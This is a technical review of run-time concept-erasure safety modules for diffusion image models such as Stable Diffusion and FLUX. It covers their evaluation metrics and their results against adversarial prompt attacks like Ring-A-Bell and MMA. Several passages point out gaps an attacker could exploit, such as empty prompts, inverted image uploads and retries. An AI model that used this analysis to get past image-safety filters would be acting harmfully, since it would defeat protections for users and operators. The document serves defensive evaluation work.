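Suppose that for automobile, s is 98.7%, the detection rate on the unerased model's pictures, and f is 40%, a made-up figure for a detector that accepts many other vehicles. ESD's 62.7% would then correspond to a true rate of about 39%, compared with about 64% if there were no false alarms. A difference of that size could easily determine which of two defences someone chooses.

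### The evidence on picture quality

The abstract also claims that IRECE works "while preserving visual quality". The evidence is a set of example images, without quality scores or human ratings.

The main set of examples covers the ten classes and three erased models, in the white-box setting with an empty prompt. According to Weng and colleagues, IRECE removed the target from every picture, left the rest similar to the reference and produced coherent transitions. But the set can't be typical, because the module's own scores imply that if one picture were drawn at random for each class and model, about 13 of the 30 would still contain the target. The examples show what a success can look like, but not how often a success looks that good or what happens to the picture in a failure.

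A low CRR cannot replace this evidence, because damage to the image also lowers CRR. A module that always returned a grey square would have a CRR of zero on any detector without false alarms. Milder damage can also lower CRR, such as a smeared patch where the cat was, or a mask so large that it removes the sofa along with the cat. A lower τ would usually lower CRR too, so a single figure at τ = 0.4 is little help in distinguishing a good method from an aggressive setting. A comparison of two modules should plot CRR against a measure of damage at several thresholds.

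### What LPIPS, FID and CLIP score measure

LPIPS compares two pictures of the same scene. It passes both through an image-recognition network, scales the features at each place to the same length, and adds up the squared differences over several layers:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_ℓ mean over places of ‖√w_ℓ ⊙ (F_ℓ(x) − F_ℓ(y))‖²

F_ℓ stands for the scaled features in layer ℓ, and the weights w_ℓ were fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A score of zero means the features are identical, and higher scores mean the pictures look less alike.

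LPIPS suits the area outside the mask, where the picture should stay the same. *PANDORA* (2026), which presents a method for removing objects from photographs, uses it for the background. IRECE has an unusually good reference for this comparison because DDIM adds no randomness. Running the same latent and prompt with the module off gives an exact control, so any difference comes from the module.

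A person or a segmentation model should draw the outline for this comparison, with a small margin around the object. If the outline came from IRECE's own mask, a module that masked nearly the whole image would leave almost no background on which to judge it.

LPIPS is the wrong measure inside the mask because many different fills can be correct. *PROVE* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found that LPIPS and pixel-based scores often improved when an object-removal model used fewer denoising steps, although the pictures looked worse. Pixel-based scores favour a smooth average over sharp detail that differs from the reference. *PROVE* also warns that scores computed only outside the mask can be nearly perfect when the removal has failed. In IRECE, for example, an empty mask leaves the picture unchanged, so LPIPS is zero but the airplane is still there. *EraseLoRA* (2025) therefore adds a separate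 removal success rate, judged by a vision-language model, to its fidelity scores.

FID compares two collections of pictures. A network called Inception turns each picture into a vector, and the score measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each cloud, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low score means the collections have similar statistics. The score can't show whether a particular picture has a seam, and it needs thousands of pictures to be stable.

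The choice of reference collection also matters. *ClickRemoval* (2026) criticises the common practice of using the original pictures, which still contain the object, because a removal method could then score well by removing nothing. It instead uses about 5,000 edited pictures without the object. It also reports Local-FID, which crops a square around the mask before comparing. The square is at least 299 pixels wide, so it covers at least a third of a 512-pixel picture, and a small patch still has only a limited effect on the score.

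FID can improve even as a model gets worse at generating objects unrelated to the erased one. In the object tests by Wei and colleagues, FID improved from 42.9 for the unerased model to 34.8 for ESD, while the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the unrelated objects fell from 94.4% to 87.8%.

CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. The CLIP model turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. It shows whether the picture still follows the user's request, but a blurred picture of a beach can still score well for the prompt "a beach". An empty prompt provides no text to compare with the picture. If the prompt names the target, a high score may mean that the defence has failed, so the test prompts should describe only what ought to remain.

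PANDORA's tests instead compare the edited region with the text "A background without any objects." This requires no user prompt, but *What "Not" to Detect* reports that vision-language models tend to overlook negation, so CLIP may respond partly to the word "objects".

### Judging the refilled region

Since no single correct fill exists, newer measures compare the fill with the rest of the scene. When Li and colleagues blurred the masked region step by step, two earlier measures of this kind, ReMOVE and CFD, eventually gave the blurred version a better score than the sharp one. This is a serious flaw because it would hide the smears that late noise replacement tends to leave.

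Li and colleagues' own measure, RC-S, slides a small window across the edge of the masked region and compares the distribution of image features on each side. Because the comparison is local, RC-S should detect a patch of smooth grey against grass even if the two have similar averages.

In November, *ERASCORE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score of the same name that searches the whole original picture instead. The score is the product of three terms, and lower is better. The first term, S, finds the most similar visible patch for each patch of the fill. If three patches had best similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average would be 0.7 and S would be 0.3. The second term repeats the search with LPIPS features, which respond to blur and seams. The third detects whole objects in the fill and measures how well they match the scene and whether they stand in front of the surface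 that should continue there.

Lee and colleagues collected rankings from 117 people on 808 pairs of images and masks. ERASCORE's rank correlation with these rankings was 0.67, higher than that of any of the 29 alternatives, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Both models are now old, so a current one might do better. ERASCORE is useful for tuning a threshold, but its scores and the human rankings still differ a good deal, so a final decision should include human ratings.

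ERASCORE needs two adjustments before it is applied to concept erasure. First, the scoring mask has to cover the whole target, because the score treats everything outside the mask as evidence of what belongs in the scene. If the mask misses an airplane's tail, the tail counts as evidence for a new airplane. Second, the operator should record replacement objects separately from ordinary damage, because the score penalises any new object in the fill. IRECE often replaces a cat or a car with something else, which is a poor result for someone who wanted a clean background but may be acceptable to an operator who only needs the original object gone.

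### A fuller test

The following tests would cover the main gaps. Each uses the same latent, prompt and erased model with the module on and off.

| Question | Pictures | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target still appear? | Every type of input the service accepts, plus attacks made with the module running | CRR, corrected with hand labels |
| Does the rest of the picture stay the same? | Uploads that contain the target and other objects | LPIPS outside a hand-checked outline |
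| Does the refilled region look real? | The same uploads | RC-S or ERASCORE, with human ratings |
| Does the picture still follow the prompt? | Edit instructions that don't name the target | CLIP score |
| Does the module leave harmless pictures alone? | Pictures without the target, including related objects | Share with a non-empty mask, and LPIPS over the whole picture |

Evaluators can add FID when they have several thousand images and a reference set without the target. It should not replace the paired comparisons, which reveal damage with far fewer images.

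The last row needs the most care, because nearly all uploads to a public service may be harmless, and the published results give no false-alarm rate for the module. Objects similar to the erased one are most at risk. Wei and colleagues found that ESD lowered the recognition rate by about 20 points for similar objects and about 7 points for randomly chosen other objects. For UCE the losses were 8.5 points and 1 point. Erasing "bicycle" also harmed results for motorbikes. IRECE could add to this loss whenever its mask extends onto a related object.

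This test also needs more pictures than the CRR test. If the module alters none of 300 harmless pictures, the operator can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. A service that handles 100,000 edits a day could still be damaging up to 1,000 of them.

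## Steering or repainting the located region instead

Noise replacement clears part of the latent but doesn't specify what to draw there. Other run-time modules steer the region away from the target as it forms, guide it with replacement text, or paint over it with a second model. Most of their tests use written prompts for nudity, so their scores can't be compared directly with IRECE's results on objects in inverted latents.

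### Guidance over the whole picture

The arithmetic of classifier-free guidance can also push a picture away from something. The simplest way is a negative prompt, which takes the place of the empty prompt in the guidance formula, as *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) sets out. Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2023 method, keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, made with a safety text c_s that names the unwanted content:

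ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + g·{[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)] − S ⊙ M ⊙ [ε(x_t, c_s) − ε(x_t, ∅)]}

The first square bracket is ordinary guidance. The second is the direction towards the unwanted content, and the minus sign reverses it. M selects which numbers in the latent to push, and S sets how hard to push them.

In Safe Latent Diffusion, M is 1 wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the safety text's by less than a fixed margin. This test compares individual numbers regardless of which object they belong to, so the push can affect any part of the picture. Early in denoising, the push can change the whole composition, so the method waits 7, 10 or 15 steps before applying it, with the shortest wait in the strongest preset. The third prediction raises U-Net passes per step from two to three. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) puts the time and memory needed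 at 1.5 times the usual.

### Detect-and-Guide trains a word for detection

*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but applies the push only where cross-attention detects nudity. The words "nude person" worked poorly as a detector because their attention map spread into the background and highlighted a cat. Li and colleagues attribute this to the broad meaning of "nude", since a cat is also unclothed.

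They therefore trained the word vectors for the job:

1. A language model wrote prompts, an image model drew them, and the researchers picked five unsafe and three safe pictures. These covered several styles, such as photographs, paintings and sculptures, and some included dogs or cats.
2. Grounded-SAM, a tool that outlines whatever a text label names, marked the exposed skin and left out hair and faces. The safe pictures got empty masks.
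3. The researchers stored the U-Net's internal features for all 50 denoising steps, using only the cross-attention layers with grids of 16 and 32 places a side. The 64-place layers were too noisy.
4. An optimiser adjusted the word vectors, and nothing else, until their attention maps matched the masks. It made 100 updates per unsafe picture, or 500 in all.

The learned embedding is used to locate a concept rather than generate it. During generation, the module compares this embedding with features the U-Net has already computed for the user's prompt, so detection needs no extra U-Net pass.

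The map then sets both the area and the strength of the guidance:

S = (5 / HW) · Area(A) ⊙ T(A), with T(A) = min(A / 0.01, 5)

M = 1[A ≥ 0.01] ⊙ M_SEGA

A is the attention map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and HW is the number of places in it. Area(A) is the size of the connected region where A is at least 0.5. M_SEGA comes from SEGA, an earlier guidance method, and keeps only the numbers where the safety direction is strongest. (The published formula for T has "max" where only "min" gives the range of 1 to 5 that the text describes.)

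If a nude figure covers 20% of the picture, the area factor is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Every place with an attention value of 0.05 or more has T = 5, so S is 5 there. For a figure covering 2% of the picture, S is 0.5 in such places. Li and colleagues scale by area because larger figures need a stronger push, but a strong push leaves artefacts on small ones.

The area factor also protects harmless pictures, where a relative threshold would still select some places. If the map has only a few scattered high values, the area factor is close to zero and the guidance has almost no effect.

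Guidance starts after five steps. The module switches it off whenever 80% or more of the map is above 0.01, because such a broad map usually means that no object has formed yet. That rule could also switch guidance off for a close-up of a body, which might fill that much of the frame.

### What Detect-and-Guide achieved

Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 931 sexual prompts from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts also used to test ESD, with four pictures per prompt. They used the detector NudeNet to count the exposed body parts that remained. To measure damage, they used 1,000 ordinary captions and a VQA score, for which a vision-language model judges how well each picture matches its caption. They also calculated FID, once against real photographs and once against the unerased model's pictures.

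| Method | Nudity detections | VQA score | FID, real photographs | FID, unerased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased model | 1,070 | 0.70 | 58.0 | 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 856 | 0.68 | 59.4 | 23.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 207 | 0.64 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| Detect-and-Guide | 86 | 0.72 | 58.2 | 23.7 |
| ESD-u | 63 | 0.63 | 58.0 | 50.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10 | 0.54 | 60.0 | 44.6 |
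| SalUn | 0 | 0.42 | 80.3 | 87.7 |

AdvUnlearn and SalUn, which change the weights, removed nearly all the nudity, but their images matched ordinary captions much less closely. Detect-and-Guide cut nudity detections by 92% with no loss on the VQA score, which makes it the best compromise in the table for a service with mostly harmless traffic.

The method changes harmless pictures more than the first FID column suggests. Its distance from the unerased model's pictures is 23.7, about the same as for the weak form of Safe Latent Diffusion. Small samples can't explain this distance, because another method in the same test scored only 1.5. The new pictures are about as good as the old ones, but many of them are different.

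The protection was also uneven. Detections of female chests fell by 94%, from 838 to 47, but detections of male chests fell by only 65%, from 91 to 32. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the words were trained on only five unsafe pictures, which may have included too few men.

Adversarial prompts got through more often. On Ring-A-Bell, detections fell from 3,279 to 389, an erase rate of 88.1%. On MMA, an attack that avoids sensitive words, they fell from 2,732 to 612, or 77.6%. Li and colleagues describe these results as in line with fine-tuning methods, which is fair for ESD-u on Ring-A-Bell (87.7%). But ESD-u reached 97.8% on MMA, and AdvUnlearn and SalUn exceeded 99% on both.

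When Li and colleagues combined their map with the mask from Safe Latent Diffusion's strong preset instead of SEGA's, the erase rate on the ordinary sexual prompts rose from 92% to 98%. The VQA score stayed at 0.72, but the distance from the unerased model grew to 28.0. This version is the better starting point for an operator who cares more about missed nudity than about small changes. Removing the area factor also raised the erase rate, to 97%, but lowered the VQA score to 0.68. Removing T cut the erase rate to 54%.

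### When the picture settles too early

Some nudity resists this kind of steering. According to Li and colleagues, certain prompts trigger an unsafe picture that the model has memorised from its training data. Denoising settles on that picture within the first few steps, after which guidance can no longer move it to a safe alternative. The module waits five steps before it starts steering, so it may begin too late. Starting sooner would mean relying on vaguer maps. Nudity that forms late, such as a figure in a painting on a gallery wall, is easier to remove.

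An inverted latent already has a finished layout, so it may behave like a memorised picture, but Li and colleagues didn't test inverted latents. The formula still works without a prompt because the safety term remains when ordinary guidance vanishes, so the module would still push against an airplane or a nude figure encoded in the latent. It is unclear whether that push would be strong enough, and the results on late guidance below are discouraging.

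### Measuring the concept before pushing

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, return to guidance over the whole picture but adjust its strength at every step. They estimate how much of the unwanted concept is present from the three predictions that the sampler already has:

presence ∝ ‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, c_s)‖²

The score is high when the prompt's effect is strong and resembles that of the unwanted text. The module adds the current score, with extra weight, to the scores from earlier steps. If the total is below a set limit, the module leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise, it calculates how much of the unwanted direction to subtract to bring the total down to the limit, multiplies that amount by a constant for safety, and subtracts the result.

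On Stable Diffusion v1.4, MMA prompts produced nudity in 94.9% of the unerased model's pictures. The rate fell to 88.5% with the strongest preset of Safe Latent Diffusion, 45.3% with a fixed negative prompt and 16.4% with Concept Removal Guidance. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, Concept Removal Guidance reduced the rate to between 1% and 2%. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because Choi and colleagues count pictures rather than body parts and neither group tested the other's method. Still, they suggest that good control over strength can achieve much of what a mask does.

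A method without a mask can also handle styles. Thirty people chose the artist of each picture from five options. They recognised Van Gogh in 83.7% of the original model's pictures and in 25.9% after the method removed his style, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Violence was harder to remove, with 25% to 30% of adversarial prompts still succeeding. Choi and colleagues also warn that results depend on a well-chosen list of negative words, and that an attacker who knows the method may get around it.

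The presence score can also fail in editing services when an image comes with no prompt. With an empty prompt, ε(x_t, c) equals ε(x_t, ∅), and the score reduces to −‖ε(x_t, ∅) − ε(x_t, c_s)‖², which is never positive. Unless the operator sets a negative limit, the module would not act on the inverted latent, even if the picture plainly contains the target. This follows from the formula, and Choi and colleagues do not report testing it.

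### Concept Corrector looks at the unfinished picture

*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks more directly whether a concept is present, by decoding DDIM's current estimate of the final image, x̂_0. Bodies and birds are already visible in this estimate while the latent still looks like noise.

The module decodes the guess into a picture twice in a run of 50 steps, after steps 10 and 30. The first check comes at almost the same point as IRECE's intervention. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters receives each picture with a list of forbidden concepts and outputs yes or no for each concept. If every output is no, generation continues unchanged.

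If the first check finds a concept, the module replaces part of the cross-attention for the rest of the run:

output = (1 − M) ⊙ Attention(prompt) + M ⊙ Attention(replacement text)

The mask M is made by thresholding the concept's attention map at its average value. Each concept has a fixed replacement text, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity or a balloon for a bird. The module also flattens the attention weights for the replacement text, because the start token would otherwise receive most of the attention and the text would have little effect.

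If only the second check finds the concept, M is 1 everywhere, because few steps remain by then and a style that emerges late usually covers the whole picture.

Meng and colleagues tested six concepts on Stable Diffusion v2.1. Nudity fell from 61.5% to 4.0% of pictures, birds from 89.5% to 3.5%, couches from 92.5% to 4.5%, Van Gogh's style from about 99% to 2.0%, and Monet's style from about 99% to 3.5%. Shocking content, a much vaguer category, fell only from 95.0% to 37.0%.

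Both checks helped reduce nudity. With only the early check, about 13% of pictures still contained nudity, and with only the late one, 40% did. The mask mainly preserved the rest of the picture. Without it, nudity was about as rare, at 3.5%, but the CLIP score for the prompt dropped from 26.5 to 20.9.

Meng and colleagues also kept their two checks but replaced the attention edit with ordinary negative guidance. Nudity remained in 48.5% of pictures, compared with 18.5% when negative guidance ran from the first step. Guidance is better at steering a picture that is still forming than at removing something already there. This is the strongest evidence against relying on steering alone for inverted latents, and it favours methods that overwrite the old content.

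The Concept Corrector paper tests one attack that uses images. The attack alters the input to an inpainting task, in which the model fills a gap in a supplied picture. It succeeded 19.3% of the time against Concept Corrector and 26.4% against SalUn, the best of the other methods. Concept Corrector seems to help with uploaded images, but a success rate of nearly one in five is still high for a service where users can retry.

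The checks are slow. On an A100 graphics card, generating a picture took 2.81 seconds without any defence, 3.95 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 8.48 with Concept Corrector. Meng and colleagues describe their method as 10.9% faster than Safe Latent Diffusion, but that figure leaves out the 4.96 seconds spent on checking. Small detectors for each concept cut the total to 4.26 seconds with similar results. However, the same detectors also scored the finished pictures, so the module could correct exactly what the test would count.

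### GuardPaint paints a replacement

Replacement text still relies on the main model to draw something safe. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model trained for that task.

An auditor, built on a standard image-recognition network, checks the partly finished picture and decides whether it shows nudity, violence or neither. Dhoot and colleagues trained it on 82,000 labelled pictures. When it finds a problem, it also produces a map of the risky places, and the highest 15% of that map becomes the mask. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made for inpainting, which they fine-tuned on safe replacements and then on a mix of safe and unsafe examples, paints five candidate repairs. The auditor scores each one:

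u = max(S − S_0 − 0.01, 0) · 1[P ≥ τ_P] · 1[F ≥ τ_F] · B

S and S_0 are the safety scores with and without the repair. P measures visual quality, including seams, and F measures agreement with the prompt. B is the auditor's confidence that the unsafe content is gone. A repair that fails either threshold scores zero. The module blends the best candidate into the latent inside the mask, and denoising continues.

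If all five candidates score zero, the original picture continues unchanged. Dhoot and colleagues present this as protection against harmful edits, but it can also let a picture the auditor has flagged as unsafe reach the user. A service should block the picture in that case. The mask's fixed 15% size is also a weakness, because a figure that fills half the frame won't fit into it.

Most of the protection depends on the auditor, which recognised only 78% of the nude pictures in its own test set. It has no category for objects, characters or styles, so adding a new target concept would require new labels and more training.

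In the recommended setting, the module audits the last two denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the DACA attack's success rate fell from 8.25% to 1.94%, and SneakPrompt's fell from 7.00% to 1.79%. On SDXL, a larger model, the MMA attack's success rate fell only from 5.25% to 3.92%, which Dhoot and colleagues describe as "near zero". They ran only the defended models and took the undefended rates from a published benchmark, so some of the smaller drops could reflect differences between the two set-ups.

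A repair adds 7 to 8 seconds per audited step on an A6000 card, or about 15 seconds in total if both audits trigger one. Harmless pictures need only the two audits. The approach makes sense where unsafe requests are rare and a clean replacement is preferable to a refusal.

Painting over content this late has one clear advantage against inverted latents, because the auditor checks a nearly finished image and the inpainter replaces the content regardless of what produced it. But Dhoot and colleagues tested the method only on prompts.

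### Editing attention values without a mask

Two further methods change what the words contribute to the picture and need no separate mask. In *CASteer* (2025), Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues look for a direction in each cross-attention layer's output that corresponds to the concept. They generate pictures from pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "junco, with Snoopy" (a junco is a small bird) and "junco", and average the layer's outputs separately for the two sets. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector s. They use 50 pairs for a character and 210 for nudity, which requires generating 100 or 420 pictures in advance.

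During generation, the module measures how much of s is in the output o at each place, and subtracts twice that amount:

o_new = o − 2·max(⟨s, o⟩, 0)·s

If the output at one location contains 0.6 of the Snoopy direction, the edit changes that amount to −0.6 and leaves all other directions unchanged. Locations where the amount is zero or negative don't change. The same calculation therefore locates the concept and removes it, and the strength of the edit at each location depends on how much of the direction is there.

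On all 4,703 I2P prompts, CASteer reduced detections of exposed body parts from 646 to 7, compared with 121 for ESD-u and 23 for AdvUnlearn. Its FID on ordinary captions was 13.0, slightly better than the original model's 14.0. It preserved related characters less well. When Snoopy was removed, the FID between Mickey Mouse pictures before and after was 89.6, compared with 22.1 for SPM, a method that adds small trained modules. But SPM removed Snoopy less thoroughly. In a user study, people still found him in 44.4% of SPM's pictures, compared with 3.3% of CASteer's.

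CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) by Upman, Jain and Gowda, targets this kind of damage. It works one stage earlier, on the value vector v of each word. Its predecessor, AdaVD, subtracts the part of v that points along the target's own value vector t. But the vector for Snoopy also contains things that Mickey Mouse needs, such as the general look of a cartoon. CARE therefore computes a different direction d from a small set of concepts to keep:

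d = (BᵀB / m + γI)⁻¹·t

v_new = v − δ·(⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩)·d

B has m rows, usually six, and each row is the value vector of a concept to keep. The factor δ is close to zero unless v resembles t. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts share.

In a made-up example, the two dimensions are "cartoon" and "Snoopy", and t is (1, 1). If the kept concepts have an average squared value of 1.5 in the cartoon dimension and 0 in the Snoopy dimension, and γ is 0.5, then d is (0.5, 2). Another cartoon character has v = (1, 0), and δ is 1. Subtraction along t leaves (0.5, −0.5), which loses half of the cartoon look. Subtraction along d leaves about (0.94, −0.24).

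The measured gains were smaller but consistent for single concepts. With Snoopy removed, Mickey's FID was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD, and Snoopy's CLIP score was also lower with CARE, at 19.4 against 20.3. When Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD, so CARE left more of Mickey in the pictures. γ also has to be set carefully. For Bruce Lee, a value of 0.2 worked well, but at 0.1 the method protected the other faces so strongly that it hardly erased him.

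Both methods are weak on the inputs where IRECE is most useful. CARE edits vectors that come entirely from the text, and CASteer edits weighted sums of them, so an empty prompt leaves both with almost nothing to change. Information about an airplane in an inverted latent would mostly pass through self-attention and the network's other layers, where neither method acts. A learned embedding goes through the values, but if it doesn't resemble the target's name, CARE's δ would stay near zero. These are inferences from the formulas, since neither method has published results on such inputs.

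### Choosing between the options

The table compares the modules. Where a work reports no timing, the runtime is an estimate based on the number of U-Net passes. The last column is inferred for every module except IRECE.

| Module | Needed in advance | Extra time per picture | What it changes | Acts on an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRECE | The target's name and an erased model | About 1% | The masked region, then whatever later steps alter | Yes |
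| Detect-and-Guide | Eight labelled pictures and 500 updates | About 50% | Mainly the detected region | Yes, but perhaps too weakly |
| Concept Removal Guidance | A list of unwanted words | About 50% | The whole picture, if the score is high | Not at the usual limits |
| Concept Corrector | A detector and a replacement text | 52% with small detectors, 202% with the large one | The masked region, or everything after a late check | Yes |
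| GuardPaint | 82,000 labelled pictures and two trained models | About 15 seconds if it repairs twice | About 15% of the picture | Yes |
| CASteer | 100 to 420 generated pictures | Small | Places where the concept's direction appears | Hardly |
| CARE | The target's name and about six concepts to keep | 0.7%, apparently on top of AdaVD | Words that resemble the target | Hardly |

The last figure may not reflect CARE's real overhead, which could be closer to 100%. In a test with ten concepts removed, AdaVD took 1.8 seconds per picture, while models with edited weights took 0.9.

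The ranking of methods can change with the number of target concepts. Guidance methods that run a separate pass for each unwanted concept slow down as concepts are added. *Six-CD* (2024) measured 170 seconds per picture for SEGA with 50 concepts, compared with about 7 seconds for most methods. A detector that checks the whole list at once avoids this slowdown, as does a single steering vector averaged over several concepts.

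Generating a picture and then editing it is usually slower than steering its generation. On FLUX-dev, a large transformer model, *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) measured 47 seconds per picture for its own guidance and an average of 123 seconds for three generate-then-edit pipelines.

For a service that accepts only text, Concept Removal Guidance and CASteer have the best published results on nudity, while CARE is the better choice for removing a character without affecting closely related ones. A service that accepts image uploads needs a module that examines the image itself. For that module, the weaknesses of noise replacement and steering suggest combining them. Detect-and-Guide's trained words could supply a more accurate mask, IRECE's noise could clear content that guidance fails to remove, and Concept Corrector's replacement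 text could guide what the model draws in its place. The extra computation would be modest because the replacement text only requires a change inside the existing attention layers. None of these papers tests the combination.

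## Protecting transformer models and image editing

Most of the modules described so far read the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and many newer models instead use a transformer, which has no separate cross-attention layers. FLUX.1-Kontext, the editing version of FLUX.1, also takes in uploaded pictures differently, so overwriting part of the latent once may no longer be enough.

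### One attention operation for text and pictures

FLUX.1 cuts its latent into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches. The model joins these tokens to the prompt's tokens in one long list, and every token can attend to every other:

Q = [Q_text; Q_out; Q_ref], with K and V built the same way

The attention formula stays the same. In these lists, "out" stands for the picture being generated and "ref" for an uploaded reference picture, present only in editing. With three groups of tokens, information can take nine routes, including one from the picture back to the text. FLUX.1 repeats this joint attention in 57 blocks. The first 19, called double-stream blocks, use separate weight matrices for text and image tokens. The other 38, called single-stream blocks, use the same matrices for both.

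A program can still extract one word's column from the joint attention table and use it as a map. However, the softmax now divides each patch's attention among more than 4,000 tokens instead of 77, so a word's share also depends on how strongly the patches attend to one another.

A word's own attention column may also miss part of the concept. Zhou and colleagues set the value vectors of a concept's words to zero. This removed Snoopy from images by Stable Diffusion v1.4 but didn't reliably remove the target concept from images by FLUX.1, whose T5 text encoder spreads a word's meaning across the whole prompt. *Z-Erase* (2026), which covers models made only of single-stream blocks, likewise describes removing a word's attention column as effective but brittle. Among older methods that edit weights, ESD made these single-stream models collapse, and *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that those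 aimed at cross-attention remove concepts from FLUX only partially.

Editing requires a larger change. Overwriting part of an inverted latent removes that part of the uploaded image. FLUX.1-Kontext, however, starts the output from pure noise and keeps the upload beside it as clean reference tokens, which the output tokens can attend to at every step. If a module added noise to the output only once, later steps could copy the unwanted content back from the reference. A defence therefore also has to restrict the output's access to the reference tokens.

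Ordinary safety filters may not cover image editing. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested four editing systems with safe and unsafe pictures, three kinds of edit request and 11 categories of risk, and found a systematic mismatch in how they treated text and images. It recorded whether each system accepted or refused a request, not whether the edited picture was harmful.

### When unsafe content enters the picture

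In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention flows between the groups of tokens at each step. They used FLUX.1-dev for text-to-image generation and FLUX.1-Kontext for editing, and averaged the results over ten prompts.

In text-to-image generation, the image patches in the single-stream blocks attend mainly to the prompt for only the first three steps. After that they attend mainly to one another, and the text has little further influence. In editing, the output's patches attend mainly to the reference image for most of the steps, and mainly to one another only in the last few.

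Attention weights alone don't prove that content moves along a route, and ten prompts is a small sample. But the ablation below fits this account, which also explains the design of the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR). UVR checks the output for unsafe patches, so it doesn't need to trace them to the prompt or the uploaded image.

### Locating the concept with stored examples

UVR compares each output patch with stored examples of the target, called anchors. To make them, Yang and colleagues generate a few unsafe pictures and use Grounded-SAM to outline the target. They then save the attention output O of every patch inside the outline at the last denoising step. Like Detect-and-Guide's trained words, the anchors are derived from labelled pictures and used in place of a plain name.

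During generation, UVR reads the attention output from the same block, the tenth single-stream block, and computes

M(h, w) = 1 if (1/n)·Σ_o O(h, w)·oᵀ/√D ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

O(h, w) is the vector of the patch at row h and column w, D is its length, and the sum runs over the n anchors o. The mask includes each patch whose average similarity to the anchors reaches the localisation threshold τ.

Because the formula takes a plain average, comparing a patch with every anchor gives the same result as comparing it once with the average anchor. A server can compute that average in advance, so extra anchors need not slow it down. But averaging also blurs different examples together, which may explain why more anchors hardly help. The share of harmful outputs was 9.3% with 29 anchors from two pictures and 8.9% with 125 anchors from eight pictures.

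The threshold applies to a score that can be compared across pictures, so the mask can stay empty when the target is absent. For Taylor Swift, Yang and colleagues report a maximum score at the first step of 0.58 in pictures of her and 0.19 in unrelated ones. For Van Gogh's style, the scores were 0.49 and 0.22. These single figures don't show how much the scores of individual pictures overlap.

Text attention remains a strong alternative to anchors in text-to-image generation. Anchors located nudity with an accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for text attention, but had a slightly higher false-positive rate on harmless pictures (6% against 5%). For weapons, both methods had an accuracy of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of 18%. If that rate is measured per picture, the module would interfere with nearly one harmless picture in five.

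### Joining and widening the mask

The first mask is often fragmented. UVR applies a softmax to the scores of all the masked patches, then sums the results within each connected group to get that group's share of the total. It keeps the smallest set of groups whose combined share reaches a threshold ρ. For example, if three groups have shares of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, a threshold of 0.3 keeps only the largest group, while a threshold of 0.8 keeps the two largest.

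Yang and colleagues use a limit of 0.3 for text-to-image generation and 0.8 for editing. The lower limit could be a problem when a picture contains two separate nude figures of about equal size. Each has a share of about 0.5, so the mask would keep only one. UVR recomputes the mask at each step and might catch the other figure later, but it has only the early steps to do so. Operators should test pictures with several figures or use the higher limit.

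UVR also widens the mask by a radius of 6 for editing, but not for text-to-image generation. If the radius is measured in patches and UVR widens the mask once, a square of 10 by 10 patches grows to about 450 patches, or 11% of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image.

### Weakening attention and adding noise

For each masked patch i, UVR changes the attention output to

O(i) = (1 − α)·Σ_j softmax(λ(i, j)·a(i, j))·V(j) + α·ε

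Here a(i, j) is the score between patch i and token j before the softmax, V(j) is the token's value vector, and ε is Gaussian noise. The factor λ controls the routes into the region:

- 0.2 for links from the core of the mask to text and reference tokens
- 0.4 for the same links from the ring added by widening
- 1.05 for links from the mask to output patches outside it, which strengthens the influence of harmless surroundings
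- 1 for all other links

These factors don't weaken every link, because multiplying a score by 0.2 moves it towards zero, which raises negative scores. The softmax weight is proportional to e^a, so scores of 5 and −5 give relative weights of 148 and 0.007. After multiplication by 0.2, the weights are 2.7 and 0.37. The region attends much less to the token that mattered most, but more to one it had almost ignored. Subtracting a constant from the scores would weaken all the links by the same factor, which might be a better way to close the route. Yang and colleagues don't report testing this.

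The noise strength α is 0.999 in the core of the mask during the early steps and zero otherwise, so noise replaces almost everything the attention operation would have added to the core in those steps. The patch keeps its earlier features because each block adds its output to what is already present, whereas noise replacement in the latent discards the old content. Replacing only the attention output may be enough in text-to-image generation, where the picture starts from pure noise and has little content to discard.

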